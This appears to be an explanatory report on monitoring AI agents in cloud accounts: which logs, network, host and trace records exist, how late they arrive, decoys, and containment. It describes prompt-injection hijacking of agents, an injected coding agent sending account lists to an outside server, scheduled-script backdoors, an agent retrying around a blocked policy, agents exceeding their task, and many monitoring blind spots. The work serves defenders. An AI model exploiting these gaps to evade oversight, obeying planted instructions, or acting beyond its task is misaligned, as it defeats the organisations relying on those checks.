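# Real-time behavioural monitoring of AI agents in cloud infrastructure, and its limits

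## What is monitored, and why agents are hard to monitor

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Companies run agents in their cloud accounts, the rented environments where they keep servers, databases and networks, to do routine work such as diagnosing service failures, resizing machines and tightening security settings. Behavioural monitoring means reading records of what an agent does while it works, and raising an alarm or stopping the agent when it goes beyond its task. The monitor relies on telemetry, the records that systems produce about their own activity, such as audit logs, network flows and process events. Attackers run agents too, so a monitor may also have to deal with an agent that nobody in the organisation started. Monitoring became a pressing concern in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI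 was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### One task and the records it leaves

Microsoft gives an example for Azure SRE Agent, which looks after services in the Azure cloud. At 3:47 a.m., an alerting service reports high memory use on an application called prod-api. The agent queries the monitoring data and finds that memory use has climbed over two hours to 94%. It checks the deployment history, finds no recent release, and retrieves a note on an earlier incident that a restart had resolved. It proposes a restart, and a person clicks to approve. The agent then runs the command and confirms that memory use has fallen to 42%.

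The steps leave records in several places. As Microsoft describes it, the agent's own log has an entry for every call to the language model, with the model's name and the amount of text in and out. It also has an entry for every tool call, with the tool's name, arguments and result. Commands in Azure's command-line tool and human approvals get separate entries, and all entries for one request share an identifier. Such entries, put in order, form an agent trace, which is the record of one agent's messages, tool calls, tool results and, where available, written reasoning.

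An agent needs a credential to change anything in a cloud account. Azure SRE Agent uses a managed identity, which is an identity for software, with secrets that Azure manages. This identity has read-only access by default, and an administrator has to grant it permission to make changes. Azure records a sign-in when software obtains an access token through a managed identity. Microsoft's report of these sign-ins groups those with the same identity, status and target into one row, which an analyst has to expand to see the time of each one.

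The agent uses its token to send the restart as an API request, a structured message from one program to another, to the control plane. The control plane is the interface through which a cloud provider's customers create and change identities, permissions, machines and networks. Azure's Activity Log then records the operation twice, once when it starts and once when it succeeds or fails, according to Microsoft's documentation. The documented fields include the caller, the caller's IP address, the contents of its token, and the role and scope under which it acted. These fields show who restarted what and under which permission. The reason for the restart, if it is recorded at all, is in the agent trace. The last sign of the task is a drop in the resource's own memory readings.

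The investigation before the restart leaves much less of a record. According to Permiso, a security company, Azure's Activity Log records write operations but not reads. If an agent looked through a dozen resources unrelated to prod-api, those reads would not appear in that log, whatever the agent's own trace contained.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has an equivalent log called CloudTrail. Agents can reach AWS through a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. AWS's sample record of one such tool call contains a copy of the request, the response, a session identifier and the running time. But the log files arrive in no particular order, and the tool names in them may lack the prefix that the agent's own software shows, so somebody has to match the two records. AWS also sells a DevOps Agent that keeps a journal of every reasoning step and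 action. The agent cannot alter entries once they are in the journal, which is meant to stop an attacker from using the agent to hide what the agent did.

The origin of a record matters as much as its contents. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) separates logging built into the agent's software from logging that intercepts traffic at a tool, gateway or system boundary. Built-in logging can directly access agent-specific information, which may include the agent's plans and rationales. Interception works without support from the agent's software. Tools such as Tetragon and Falco operate at a still lower level, and *guardscope* (2026) describes them as recording process activity across a machine's whole operating system. Only interception and these lower-level tools still work against an outsider's agent, because it does not carry the organisation's logging code.

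### Four cases behind one API call

Suppose the Activity Log contains a single line: the agent's managed identity restarted prod-api, successfully. At least four histories fit it.

The agent may have been doing its job, as in the example.

Alternatively, the organisation's own agent may have exceeded its task. For example, someone may have asked it only for a diagnosis, but it had write permission and restarted the service. This is an out-of-scope action, meaning one that goes beyond what the agent's task and owner authorised, whether or not its credentials permitted it. In a request for public comment published in January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, lists harmful actions taken without adversarial input among the distinct risks of agents (Federal Register, 2026). It gives the example of specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal terms of an objective but defeats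 its purpose.

An attacker can also hijack an agent through text that it reads. FedScoop, a trade publication, describes hijacking as an attack in which the agent takes in data containing malicious instructions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains that language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. It calls the result an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system whose legitimate authority someone else can exploit for their own ends. Cloud agents are particularly exposed because their work involves reading text written by other people. AWS warns that users who can modify logs or resource tags can plant instructions there for its DevOps Agent to process. An attacker can therefore reach an agent through the same telemetry it examines to find faults.

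In the remaining case, an outside attacker's agent uses stolen credentials. The organisation has no access to the agent's prompts, tool results or reasoning, only to the traces it leaves on the systems it accesses, which are recorded under a legitimate identity. In an annotated intrusion log from AWS, the calls appear under the compromised role, and an analyst has to connect them using the source address and another recurring field.

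The same call can occur in all four cases because permission is the same in each, and the control plane checks permission but cannot check the purpose of the call. Microsoft makes a related distinction in its own product, where permissions determine whether the agent can reach a resource and a separate setting determines whether it must ask first.

These cases differ mostly in the events surrounding the call. Jon Baker of the security firm AttackIQ, in IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, says that an external attacker's agent might not behave very differently from an organisation's own agent pushing against its guardrails, and advises looking at what happened before and after. For prod-api, a legitimate restart follows an alert, a memory query and an approval. An overreaching agent's trace shows a task that didn't call for a restart. A hijacked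 agent's trace should contain the planted text, followed by a change in the agent's behaviour. An intruder's restart has a control-plane record but no matching agent trace, which is a useful sign if the organisation keeps both records and can match them.

Labels on identities help with part of this. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* warns that when agents borrow human credentials, nobody can tell the two apart in an audit log, and that sharing one account among several agents makes it harder to tell which of them took an action. It recommends a dedicated role for each type of agent. AWS marks requests that come through its managed MCP servers, and Microsoft lets administrators filter sign-in records to show only agents. These measures separate agents from people, but they don't distinguish a hijacked agent from the same agent working normally, since its identity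 and label are the same in both cases.

Agents are also harder to monitor than people or ordinary scripts because they work fast and vary their actions. Paul Reid, also of AttackIQ, told IT Brew that agents work with "overwhelming speed and force" and that many organisations lack the telemetry and tooling to follow how data moves. A script runs the same action every time, so any departure is suspicious. Microsoft says its agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart on one occasion and extra capacity on another, and presents this as an advantage. Such variation widens the range of normal behaviour, and a good deal of misbehaviour may fall within that range.

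### Three ways of deciding that behaviour is wrong

A fixed rule is the simplest kind of check. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as requiring the user's approval before a certain tool is used, or forbidding external network calls after the agent accesses a certain class of data unless that data has first been sanitised. Azure SRE Agent has such rules built in and refuses every delete command. Rules take little compute and are easy to explain, but they cover only what somebody foresaw, and they need the right data. A rule applied to a log has three possible outcomes (complied, violated or undecidable), and *Auditable Agents* proves that if a field the rule requires is missing from every relevant entry, the outcome is undecidable however many events the log holds. For example, a log that records a database call without the query is of little help in finding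 out which customers' data the agent took.

A monitor can also compare behaviour with a baseline, a statistical or rule-based description of what is normal. Reid and Baker recommend learning which tools and data the agents ordinarily use, then looking for unusual resources and for operations that make no sense given the agent's role. This method needs no advance list of bad behaviour, but unusual behaviour is not the same as wrong behaviour. An agent facing a new kind of failure departs from the baseline while doing its job properly, and a hijacked agent stays within the baseline if it restarts a service that it normally restarts every week.

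In the third method, another language model reads the task and the trace and judges whether the actions fit the task. When that model checks the agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, this is called chain-of-thought monitoring. Only this method directly compares the actions with the task, so it is the natural choice for detecting a restart that nobody asked for. It is also expensive to run. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) notes that continuous reading becomes difficult when many agents generate events at once, and cites a benchmark on which model-based monitors that missed fewer incidents raised more false alarms. The NCSC's point also applies to the monitor, which reads the same planted text as the agent and has the same difficulty telling data from instructions.

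Three ratios describe how well any of these methods works. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of *harmless* cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. With $TP$ for harmful cases flagged, $FN$ for harmful cases missed, $FP$ for harmless cases flagged and $TN$ for harmless cases passed over:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{false-positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

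Precision, unlike the other two, depends directly on how common harmful cases are in the traffic that the monitor reads.

### Before the action or after it

Each method can be used inline, where an action must pass a check before it runs, or afterwards, by examining the logs.

The approval button in the prod-api example is an inline check with a person as the judge. Software can also be the judge, as in the gateways *guardscope* describes, which apply a policy decision to every tool call. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* uses two methods in sequence. Agents send their events to an isolated logging environment, where a rule-based gate selects certain pending actions. A language model, which takes more compute than the rules, audits only those actions while they wait and can block them.

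An inline check covers only the actions that pass through it. According to Microsoft, Azure SRE Agent's review mode shows an approval button for operations on Azure infrastructure, but the agent sends emails and chat messages without approval unless an administrator adds further controls. Incident response plans and scheduled tasks run in autonomous mode by default, so the agent acts first and reports afterwards. In AWS, an administrator can forbid deletions in requests marked as coming through a managed MCP server, but the rule does not apply to an intruder who uses the same credentials from elsewhere, because those requests lack the mark.

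An inline check can also use only the history so far. Several steps may each look harmless but be harmful together, and a later check can examine them together. However, a later check relies on the records that survive, and it happens after the agent has acted. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy, rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. If the log holds only the final email, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got round the policy.

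### What "real time" means

A monitor's speed depends on several delays, which different systems and people cause. Log delay is the time from an event to when a detector can read its record. Azure stores a separate timestamp for when an event became available for querying, according to Microsoft's documentation, so a customer can measure this delay by subtracting the time of the event. Detection delay runs from the first out-of-scope action to the alert and includes log delay. Response delay runs from the alert to containment, when the agent can no longer act because a person or an automatic system has cut off its process, network path and credentials. Containment requires all three because stopping a process achieves little if a copy of the credential is in use on another machine.

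If an agent takes $r$ actions a minute, and the detection and response delays are $D$ and $R$ minutes, the number of actions it can take before containment is roughly

$$N \approx r\,(D+R)$$

A delay that was tolerable for a human operator therefore lets through many more actions when the action rate $r$ is large. An inline check that blocks the first out-of-scope action prevents all damage from that route. If the check only raises an alarm, it removes the log delay but leaves the response delay unchanged.

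The evidence on these quantities comes from five kinds of source. Platform documentation shows which records exist and how late the provider expects them to arrive, but not how customers configure them. Detection theory relates false alarms, missed cases and speed, under assumptions that real traffic may not meet. Controlled tests can measure recall and the false-positive rate because the experimenters know which cases are harmful, usually because they built them. Organisations that use monitors daily can report how many alerts they get and how many are real, but not how many harmful cases they missed. Incident reports give actual delays from first action to containment, but only for incidents that somebody noticed.

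## The behavioural signals that cloud systems record

A monitor can only assess behaviour that some system has recorded, and cloud customers have to turn on several of the most useful records themselves. Google's Agent Platform Threat Detection, for example, covers agents that customers run on Agent Runtime, Google's hosting service for agents. Google Cloud lists 39 findings from the environment where an agent runs, such as a search for private keys, and 20 from the control plane, such as an agent granting a sensitive role. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes most of the detectors and, for 14 of the control-plane ones, gives the log that the detector needs and the default severity of the alert. Microsoft describes similar coverage in its Defender products, including credential exposure, data theft and unusual execution patterns.

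Most of Google's findings correspond to known steps in an attack, so they are better suited to detecting intruders and hijacked agents than an organisation's own agent that exceeds its task. None of them covers an agent that restarts prod-api after someone asked it only for a diagnosis. They also don't cover agents that customers host elsewhere, such as on a rented virtual machine. Google Cloud has some comparable findings for identities in general, such as one for an identity that looks up its own permissions, and those don't depend on where the agent runs.

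### Control-plane and identity records

Control-plane logs record changes to the account itself. AWS's *Logging management events* (2025) gives the example of attaching a permission policy to a role. AWS records such events by default, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says that customers cannot turn off its equivalent, the Admin Activity log. These logs will usually record an agent's attempt to widen its own access.

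Several of Google's findings concern one identity using another's permissions. Software on Google Cloud normally acts under a service account, much like the managed identity of Azure SRE Agent. If account A has permission to create tokens for account B, an agent running as A can obtain a token for B and then act with B's permissions. A monitor can look for the token request. Google's detectors flag requests that cross from one customer project to another, and requests that use particular signing or delegation methods. Newer findings cover the earlier step of granting an agent the role that lets it create such tokens across a project, a folder of projects or an organisation.

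Ordinary work produces many of the same records as misuse. Deployment tools, for example, also borrow a more powerful account for a few minutes. Google flags an agent that repeatedly meets permission-denied errors while attempting changes across several services. An intruder testing a stolen credential might cause those errors, but so would a legitimate agent whose permissions an administrator had reduced that morning. An agent that looks up its own roles may be planning to escalate its privileges or working out why its last call failed. Google rates that finding Low if the lookup was authorised and High if it wasn't. Nine of the other 13 control-plane detectors in the overview are always rated Low by default. The three that are always rated High detect data copied outside the organisation or into a public storage bucket.

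Reads leave a larger gap in the logs than changes do. Google records most reads separately, in Data Access logs, along with changes to the data that customers store. These logs are off by default for every service except BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, because they can be very large, and turning them on may add to the bill. Google Cloud's *Overview of Event Threat Detection* notes that each rule specifies the logs it needs. Seven of the 14 control-plane detectors described in the agent overview need Data Access logs that are off by default: the permission lookup, four kinds of token generation and two kinds of database export. Google enables the detectors by default but not these logs, so an administrator could see an active detector with no findings and conclude that nothing had happened.

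AWS makes a similar division. AWS's *Logging data events* classifies reading or deleting a stored file, or running a function, as a data event, and CloudTrail does not log data events by default. Data events also include activity in AgentCore, AWS's platform for agents, such as calls to its agent runtime, tool gateway, memory, browser and code interpreter. A customer therefore has to turn on and pay for AWS's record of what an agent did with these tools.

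Google's MCP servers, through which agents call its services, follow the same pattern. In announcing more than 50 managed servers, Google Cloud said that every one of its services now supports MCP by default. Data Access logs for these servers are off by default, according to its logging documentation, although the announcement promised "full observability" with the help of audit logs. Calls that change a resource's settings still go to the Admin Activity log. A customer who relies on the defaults can therefore see that an agent changed a database's configuration, but may not see that the agent read the records in it.

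A provider can close part of this gap by collecting the data itself. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection*, the AI workload option in GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, receives data events from AgentCore and related services through its own channel, whose settings the account owner cannot modify. Detection works even if the customer never configured a log. However, the channel sends events to GuardDuty for analysis, so an investigator who wants to search the raw events would presumably still need the customer's own log.

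Some details are missing even when every log is on. Google writes no audit logs for resources that anyone can access without an account. When one Google service calls another, Google replaces the caller's IP address with "private". If a read fails because the caller lacks permission, Google may also redact the caller's email address unless the caller is a service account. This is another reason to give agents their own identities, since an agent that uses an employee's account may be harder to identify in the failed reads an investigator would want to examine.

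### Network records

A network flow record gives the two addresses and ports, the protocol, the time and the amount of data, but none of the content. DNS logs add the names that a machine looked up before connecting. A monitor can use these records to detect a destination that the agent has never contacted, an unusual volume of outbound data, or a port sweep, in which a machine probes others to find out which services they offer. Google's definition of a port sweep covers both horizontal sweeps (many machines) and vertical ones (many ports on one machine).

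Google lists the agent's output logs, rather than network flows, as the source for its port-scan detector for agents. These logs contain the text that the agent's software prints as it runs. Google also uses them to detect agents that fetch a credential from the metadata server, an internal service that supplies machines with tokens. A scan that printed nothing would therefore leave the port-scan detector without evidence, even if a flow log recorded every connection.

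Other network findings come from monitoring inside the machine. Google's runtime detectors compare web addresses in a program's arguments with a list of unsafe sites. They also flag programs that communicate in the protocol used for cryptocurrency mining and look for reverse shells, where a process takes its input from a remote connection so that an outsider can give it commands. This evidence is more specific than a flow record because it identifies the program responsible.

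Normal agent work can look suspicious in network records. An agent investigating an outage may test the same port on twenty machines to see which respond, and installing a software package may involve several unfamiliar domains. A nightly backup sends out more data than most thefts. Microsoft (2026) warns that data theft through an agent may blend in with the agent's normal activity and be harder to detect than direct access to a database. This is plausible because an agent that answers questions about a database normally reads records and sends them to people. Agents also send long encrypted messages to their model's provider all day, and a flow record can't show whether a message contains a routine error log or a customer list. Network records also don't cover actions that stay on one machine, such as deleting its files.

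### Host records and eBPF

To open a file, start another program or connect to a network, a program must send a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sensor in the kernel can therefore record these actions for every program on the machine.

On Linux, many such sensors use eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), which runs small programs inside the kernel without modifying it. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. An administrator attaches an eBPF program to a hook, which is a point in the kernel such as the start of a new process. Before the kernel loads the program, a verifier checks it and rejects any program that it cannot establish is safe, for instance that it accesses only valid memory and cannot run forever. The kernel then runs the program each time execution reaches the hook. The program can store information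 between runs in tables called maps, and it sends its records through a buffer to ordinary software outside the kernel.

The resulting record might show that a process started a shell, which opened a file of passwords and then connected to an outside address. Google's runtime findings rely on events at this level. The findings cover escapes from a container (the isolated environment in which the agent runs), attempts to gain administrator rights, bulk deletion and known malicious programs. A machine-learning model also checks the Bash and Python scripts that agents run for malicious code. Four findings in the newer list concern malicious skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities.

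Coding agents do many of these things for good reasons. Google flags the launch of a compiler inside a container because attackers build tools there, but a coding agent may compile software dozens of times a day. The finding for "unexpected" shells is meant for programs that do not normally start them, but a shell is the main tool of many agents. Copying files to a remote machine is also a normal step in deployment. These findings are more informative for an agent with a narrow job, such as answering billing questions, because it has no reason to run a compiler.

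Host sensors also reveal little about what an agent does through a cloud provider's API. When an agent deletes a database this way, its own machine only makes an encrypted connection to the provider, much as it would for a harmless query. The deletion happens elsewhere and appears in the control-plane log. Cui and colleagues also assume that the kernel is trustworthy, so their sensor offers no assurance once an intruder controls the kernel. The watcher process in Google's service can take up to a minute to start collecting information, which could be most of the life of a short task. It also discards everything that it doesn't classify as an incident, so analysts who later learn of a new form of attack have nothing to re-examine.

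### What the agent's own log leaves out

Of all these records, only agent traces contain the task. Tools such as LangSmith and Langfuse assemble these traces from the events that the agent's software reports. A monitor can check the order of the calls, their arguments and how often they repeat. If the agent in the prod-api example had opened a store of passwords before proposing the restart, both the tool it called and the argument would have been out of place. If it had made the same failing query forty times, the repetition would have looked wrong even though each call looked normal on its own.

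Traces of legitimate work also vary. An agent may try an unusual tool because the usual one is down, or read a file that seems unrelated because an error message mentions it. The agent's written reasoning helps explain such detours, but it may leave out the actual reason for an action.

The more basic problem is that a tool call can set off a lot of activity that the trace does not contain. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that is supposed to tidy up code but reads a malicious instruction on a web page and inserts a backdoor, a hidden way into the program. The agent's log records that it successfully executed a script, and a system monitor records that a shell wrote to a file. Both records are accurate, but neither shows that the file change had nothing to do with the task. Cui and colleagues make the same point about scripts that an agent writes as it works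 and the processes those scripts start.

Sysdig, a company that sells monitoring software for cloud systems, claims that about seven processes run for every action an agent writes in its log. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, which reports the claim alongside the launch of Sysdig's product, does not explain which agents the company measured or how. The ratio probably varies greatly between tasks, since one command to build a large program can start hundreds of processes. A high ratio isn't in itself a sign of misbehaviour, but it gives an idea of how much a reviewer might miss by reading only the log.

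The agent's log can also be wrong. Sysdig's chief technology officer, Loris Degioanni, argues that an agent can misreport a tool call but cannot rewrite its interactions with the system, and that a mismatch between the agent's report and those interactions counts as a detection. This is reasonable, but if a logged action normally involves several processes, comparing counts alone would raise alarms constantly. A monitor needs to work out which processes belong to which instruction.

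### Joining the agent's words to the machine's actions

Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight, which uses eBPF to record an agent's messages and system activity from outside the agent's software. Agents encrypt their messages to the model, so AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the functions that send and receive data in the encryption library on the agent's machine, where it can copy the text in readable form. Other eBPF programs record new processes, file openings and network connections. A filter in the kernel discards events that do not come from the agent or its descendant processes.

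Separate software then links each model response to the actions it led to, using three kinds of evidence:

- *Process lineage*: the agent's process started the process that acted, directly or through others.
- *Time*: the action followed the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- *Arguments*: a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

AgentSight passes the combined trace to another language model, which is instructed to act as a security analyst and returns an explanation and a confidence score. In one test, Zheng and colleagues had a coding agent download and build a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server, supposedly as part of the build. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the actions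 as inconsistent with the stated goal. Monitoring made the agent take 2.9% longer on average across three coding tasks.

These results show that the method can work and is cheap to run, before counting the second model's fees, but they don't show how reliable it is. Zheng and colleagues report case studies without harmless runs for comparison, so they have no false-positive rate. AgentSight also requires access to the machine that runs the agent, so it can't join the two records for an outside attacker's agent.

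Delayed actions are another difficulty. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a hijacked agent writes a script and adds it to the machine's job scheduler. An hour later, the scheduler runs the script, which connects to the attacker. AgentSight's filter discards these events because the agent's process has ended and the scheduler was never descended from it. The delay is also far longer than half a second. An ordinary agent trace would contain the edit to the schedule but not the connection. A conventional kernel sensor could record the connection and perhaps trace the script to the agent's process, but wouldn't record the instruction that prompted the script.

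Bao and colleagues built AgentLoupe to solve this. It gives each exchange with the model a label inside the kernel. A new process inherits the label of the process that started it. When a labelled process writes a file, the label attaches to the file and passes to any process that later opens it. In the scheduler example, AgentLoupe used the label to trace the network connection back to the original request. It also linked two separate sessions in which one agent planted an instruction in a shared file and another agent later obeyed it. AgentLoupe increased running time by 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same tasks.

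These labels can spread to a lot of unrelated activity if a labelled process writes to a file that many other processes read. Bao and colleagues limit this by starting a new label with each independent prompt, but they acknowledge that they have not measured how often the system makes false links or misses real ones. Agent-Warden, built by Cui and colleagues, follows processes and regular files in a similar way without reading the model traffic, so it can connect an action to an agent but not to a prompt. It errs on the side of linking too much. For example, it associates a parent process with whatever influenced a child that has just ended.

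### Resource use

Providers charge for model use by the token, a unit of text usually a few characters long, so billing data provide a continuous record of an agent's activity. Monitors can also track the number of model calls, processor load and the health of the services that the agent manages. A sudden rise in usage may mean that an agent is stuck in a loop, that an intruder is using the organisation's machines, or that someone is running models with a stolen key. AWS's GuardDuty reports unusual model use as a finding, and *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* states that such findings identify the access key and the identity that invoked the model.

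Zheng and colleagues describe a research agent that got stuck in a loop. It called a web-search tool with incorrect arguments, received an error and kept repeating the same call. AgentSight detected the abnormal consumption and passed the trace to its second model, which identified the repeated tool error as the cause. The agent wasn't malicious, but it was spending money without making progress.

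Repetition also occurs when agents are working properly. In another of the AgentSight cases, six coding agents shared a project, and some retried many times because they kept needing the same locked files. This was inefficient but did no harm. A large task may also use many more tokens than the previous ten without anything having gone wrong.

A service outage shows up in the affected service, but an analyst has to match the time of the outage with control-plane records to find the responsible identity. Some of the most harmful actions hardly affect resource figures. For example, an agent can make a private database public with one API call. An outside attacker's model costs also appear on the attacker's bill, unless the attacker is using the victim's account.

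### Decoy credentials and systems

The records described so far all mix harmful behaviour with normal work. Decoys are meant to avoid this by offering intruders something that no legitimate task requires. Honeypots are decoy systems, and honeytokens are decoy data. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials as the original kinds of honeytoken, and mentions online services that generate documents and web links that raise an alert when opened. The defender needs no baseline of normal behaviour, because in principle any use of a decoy is suspicious.

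Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested this on AI agents with a small mock database in which a debugging page deliberately exposed a real key. In two exploratory sessions, an agent running a small language model ignored every decoy elsewhere on the system, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. It did not need to explore because the real key was enough to reach its goal.

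Ghifiardi then moved the decoy to where the real key had been and ran 60 sessions with another small model:

| Setup | Agent exported the records | System revoked the agent's access |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging page reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Debugging page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Debugging page reveals a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the flaw alone prevented the theft, and the decoy added no measurable protection. The decoy did identify the attacker in 19 of the 20 sessions, which removing the page could not do. In the other session, the agent read the decoy but submitted a different, unrecognised key. The 95% detection rate comes from a favourable case, since Ghifiardi told the agents where to look and used one artificial target. Larger models might behave differently. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attacking agents can also recognise honeypots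 and avoid them.

The same experiments suggest that legitimate agents sometimes use decoys too. In a trial with several agents, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the debugging page anyway, used the decoy key it found there instead, and lost its access. A legitimate agent in another trial saw the decoy and left it alone. A person with a working key would have little reason to swap it for one found on a debugging page, but an agent may treat any credential it finds as useful. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding with a reversible measure, such as the 15-minute suspension in these tests.

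Defenders can also put decoys in an agent's own prompt to detect leaks. In a prototype from *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), the software that runs the tools holds the real credentials, while the text that the model reads contains fake ones. If a fake credential appears in the agent's output, something has induced the agent to reveal secrets. The design does not cover credentials in tool-call arguments, a significant omission because agents often use credentials there. Decoys of any kind also don't detect an agent that misuses resources it has permission to use, such as one that restarts prod-api without being asked.

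### The layers compared

| Layer | Signals of possible misbehaviour | Legitimate work that looks the same | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control plane and identity | New roles, unusual token requests, bursts of permission denials, borrowed service accounts | Deployments, troubleshooting an access error, work after a change in permissions | The purpose of a call; many reads and agent tool calls, because data-access logging is mostly off by default |
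| Network | Port sweeps, new destinations, unusual DNS queries, large outbound transfers | Connectivity tests, package installation, backups | Encrypted content; actions that stay on one machine |
| Host | Unexpected shells, searches for keys, malicious scripts, bulk deletion | Compiling code, running scripts, copying files during a deployment | The task behind an action; the effects of cloud API calls; an intruder who controls the kernel |
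| Agent trace | Tools out of order, unsuitable arguments, repeated calls, reasoning that departs from the task | Retries, a new way round a fault | Processes that a tool call starts; delayed actions; agents that belong to an attacker |
| Resource use | Jumps in tokens or cost, loops, mining, service outages | Large tasks, retries over locked files, approved restarts | Harmful actions that take a single cheap call; models that an attacker pays for |
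| Decoys | Any use of a fake credential, file or system | A legitimate agent that picks up a credential it finds | Intruders who never meet the decoy or who recognise it; misuse of permitted resources |

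## How late the records arrive and how quickly access can be cut

A record can take from seconds to 20 minutes to reach a detector, although cloud providers often describe their monitoring as "near real-time". Cutting off an agent then takes more time, because the provider has to spread the change across many servers. Providers publish figures for many of these delays, but most are averages or typical values, and none is a guarantee of when a record will arrive.

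### How long the logs take

AWS delivers CloudTrail records as files to the customer's storage. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, the files arrive about 5 minutes after an API call on average, but AWS does not guarantee this time. If a configuration mistake makes the storage unreachable, AWS keeps trying to deliver the files for 30 days, so some records could arrive weeks late.

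Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured how long CloudTrail records took to arrive over one week in the accounts of Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for cloud systems. The average delay was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of records arrived within just over 5 minutes. Fewer than 1 in 3,000 took longer than 10 minutes, but the slowest took more than 16 hours. Cox found nothing about the late events that explained their delay.

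Records took longer to arrive from regions (groups of AWS data centres in one part of the world) that had little activity. Almost every record from one such region took 5 minutes, compared with an average of 2 minutes 44 seconds in Tracebit's busiest region. Cox suggests that the first event in a region starts a five-minute timer and that AWS delivers everything it has collected when the timer runs out. An event four minutes into that period would wait one minute, while an isolated event would wait all five. These figures come from one company's AWS accounts in 2023, so other customers may see different delays.

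Other records are also delayed. The figures below come from AWS's *Flow log records*, Google Cloud's *When to expect findings in Security Command Center* (the service where Google's alerts appear), and the China edition of Microsoft's guide to Azure Monitor.

| Record or alert | Stated delay | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| AWS flow log: collecting the traffic | Up to 10 min by default, or up to 1 min if the customer chooses | Maximum |
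| AWS flow log: delivery afterwards | About 5 min to AWS's log service, about 10 min to file storage | Typical, on a "best effort" basis |
| Azure Activity Log | 3 to 20 min | Range |
| Azure resource logs | 3 to 10 min | Usual range |
| Google alerts based on logs | Under 15 min after a service writes the log | General |
| Google memory scans of virtual machines | Every 30 min | Schedule |

The two flow-log delays add up, so with the default settings, a connection at the start of a ten-minute collection period may not appear in file storage for 20 minutes. Choosing the one-minute period and sending the records to AWS's log service instead reduces this to about 6 minutes. On machines that use Nitro, AWS's newer hardware design, the collection period is never longer than a minute.

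Microsoft also gives an average of under 10 seconds for taking in log data, but this covers only the last stage, after a record has reached Azure Monitor. A detector that relies on the Activity Log could receive the record of the prod-api restart 20 minutes after it happened. Sign-in records may be quicker. michev.info's *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data* reproduces figures that Microsoft used to publish, in which 95% of sign-in records appeared within 2 minutes and 99% within 5.

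"Near real-time" can also mean quite different speeds. Google Cloud uses the term for alerts about the agents it hosts, but gives the delay for the same alerts as "minutes" in its list of delays.

Turning on monitoring during an incident takes much longer. Google's agent detectors can take up to three and a half hours to start working in a newly added project. Microsoft tells customers to expect about 24 hours before identity logs first appear in a newly connected security tool, and up to three days before they appear in a Log Analytics workspace, where analysts search Azure's logs.

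### Alerts that do not wait for log files

CloudTrail can also send events to EventBridge, an AWS service that passes events on to other software. When an event matches a rule the customer has written, EventBridge starts a program or notifies someone. AWS describes this as near real-time. In an AWS sample log of a failed attempt, EventBridge tried to start the receiving program 62 milliseconds after the event arrived. That excludes the time the event took to reach EventBridge after the API call, so a total of several seconds seems a reasonable guess.

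This faster route, through EventBridge, has gaps. It works only if the customer has switched on CloudTrail logging, and by default its rules ignore read-only management calls, such as a request to list the machines in an account. An agent exploring an account could therefore go unnoticed until it changed something. AWS also notes that some services send events on a best-effort basis, so in rare cases an event never arrives. It makes sense to use EventBridge for speed and check the log files afterwards for anything it missed.

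AWS's threat-detection service, GuardDuty, also sends its findings through EventBridge. According to AWS's *Processing GuardDuty findings with Amazon EventBridge*, it sends each new finding in near real-time, and an older AWS support page gives the delay as 5 minutes or less. Neither description includes the time GuardDuty needs to receive and analyse the event before it produces a finding.

GuardDuty takes longer to report repeats of a finding. It groups them and reports them every six hours by default, although an administrator can shorten this to one hour or 15 minutes. If an analyst dismisses the first alert as a false alarm, the next notification may come six hours later. Customers can also write rules to suppress findings, which GuardDuty then doesn't send to EventBridge. An organisation that suppresses a finding because its own agent often triggers it won't be notified when a hijacked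 version of that agent triggers the same finding.

### Stopping the process and blocking the network

An alert doesn't stop anything by itself. Responders still have to cut off the agent's process, network path and credentials.

Stopping the process is usually the quickest step if the organisation runs the agent itself. The agent can then make no more calls, but any script it has scheduled may still run later, like the one in the AgentLoupe example. Shutting down the whole container or virtual machine also stops the scripts inside it. An automatic response should check repeatedly that the shutdown worked, because AWS's *Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API* warns that the result of one command may not be immediately visible to the next. The organisation can't stop an outside attacker's agent this way, because it runs on the attacker's own computers.

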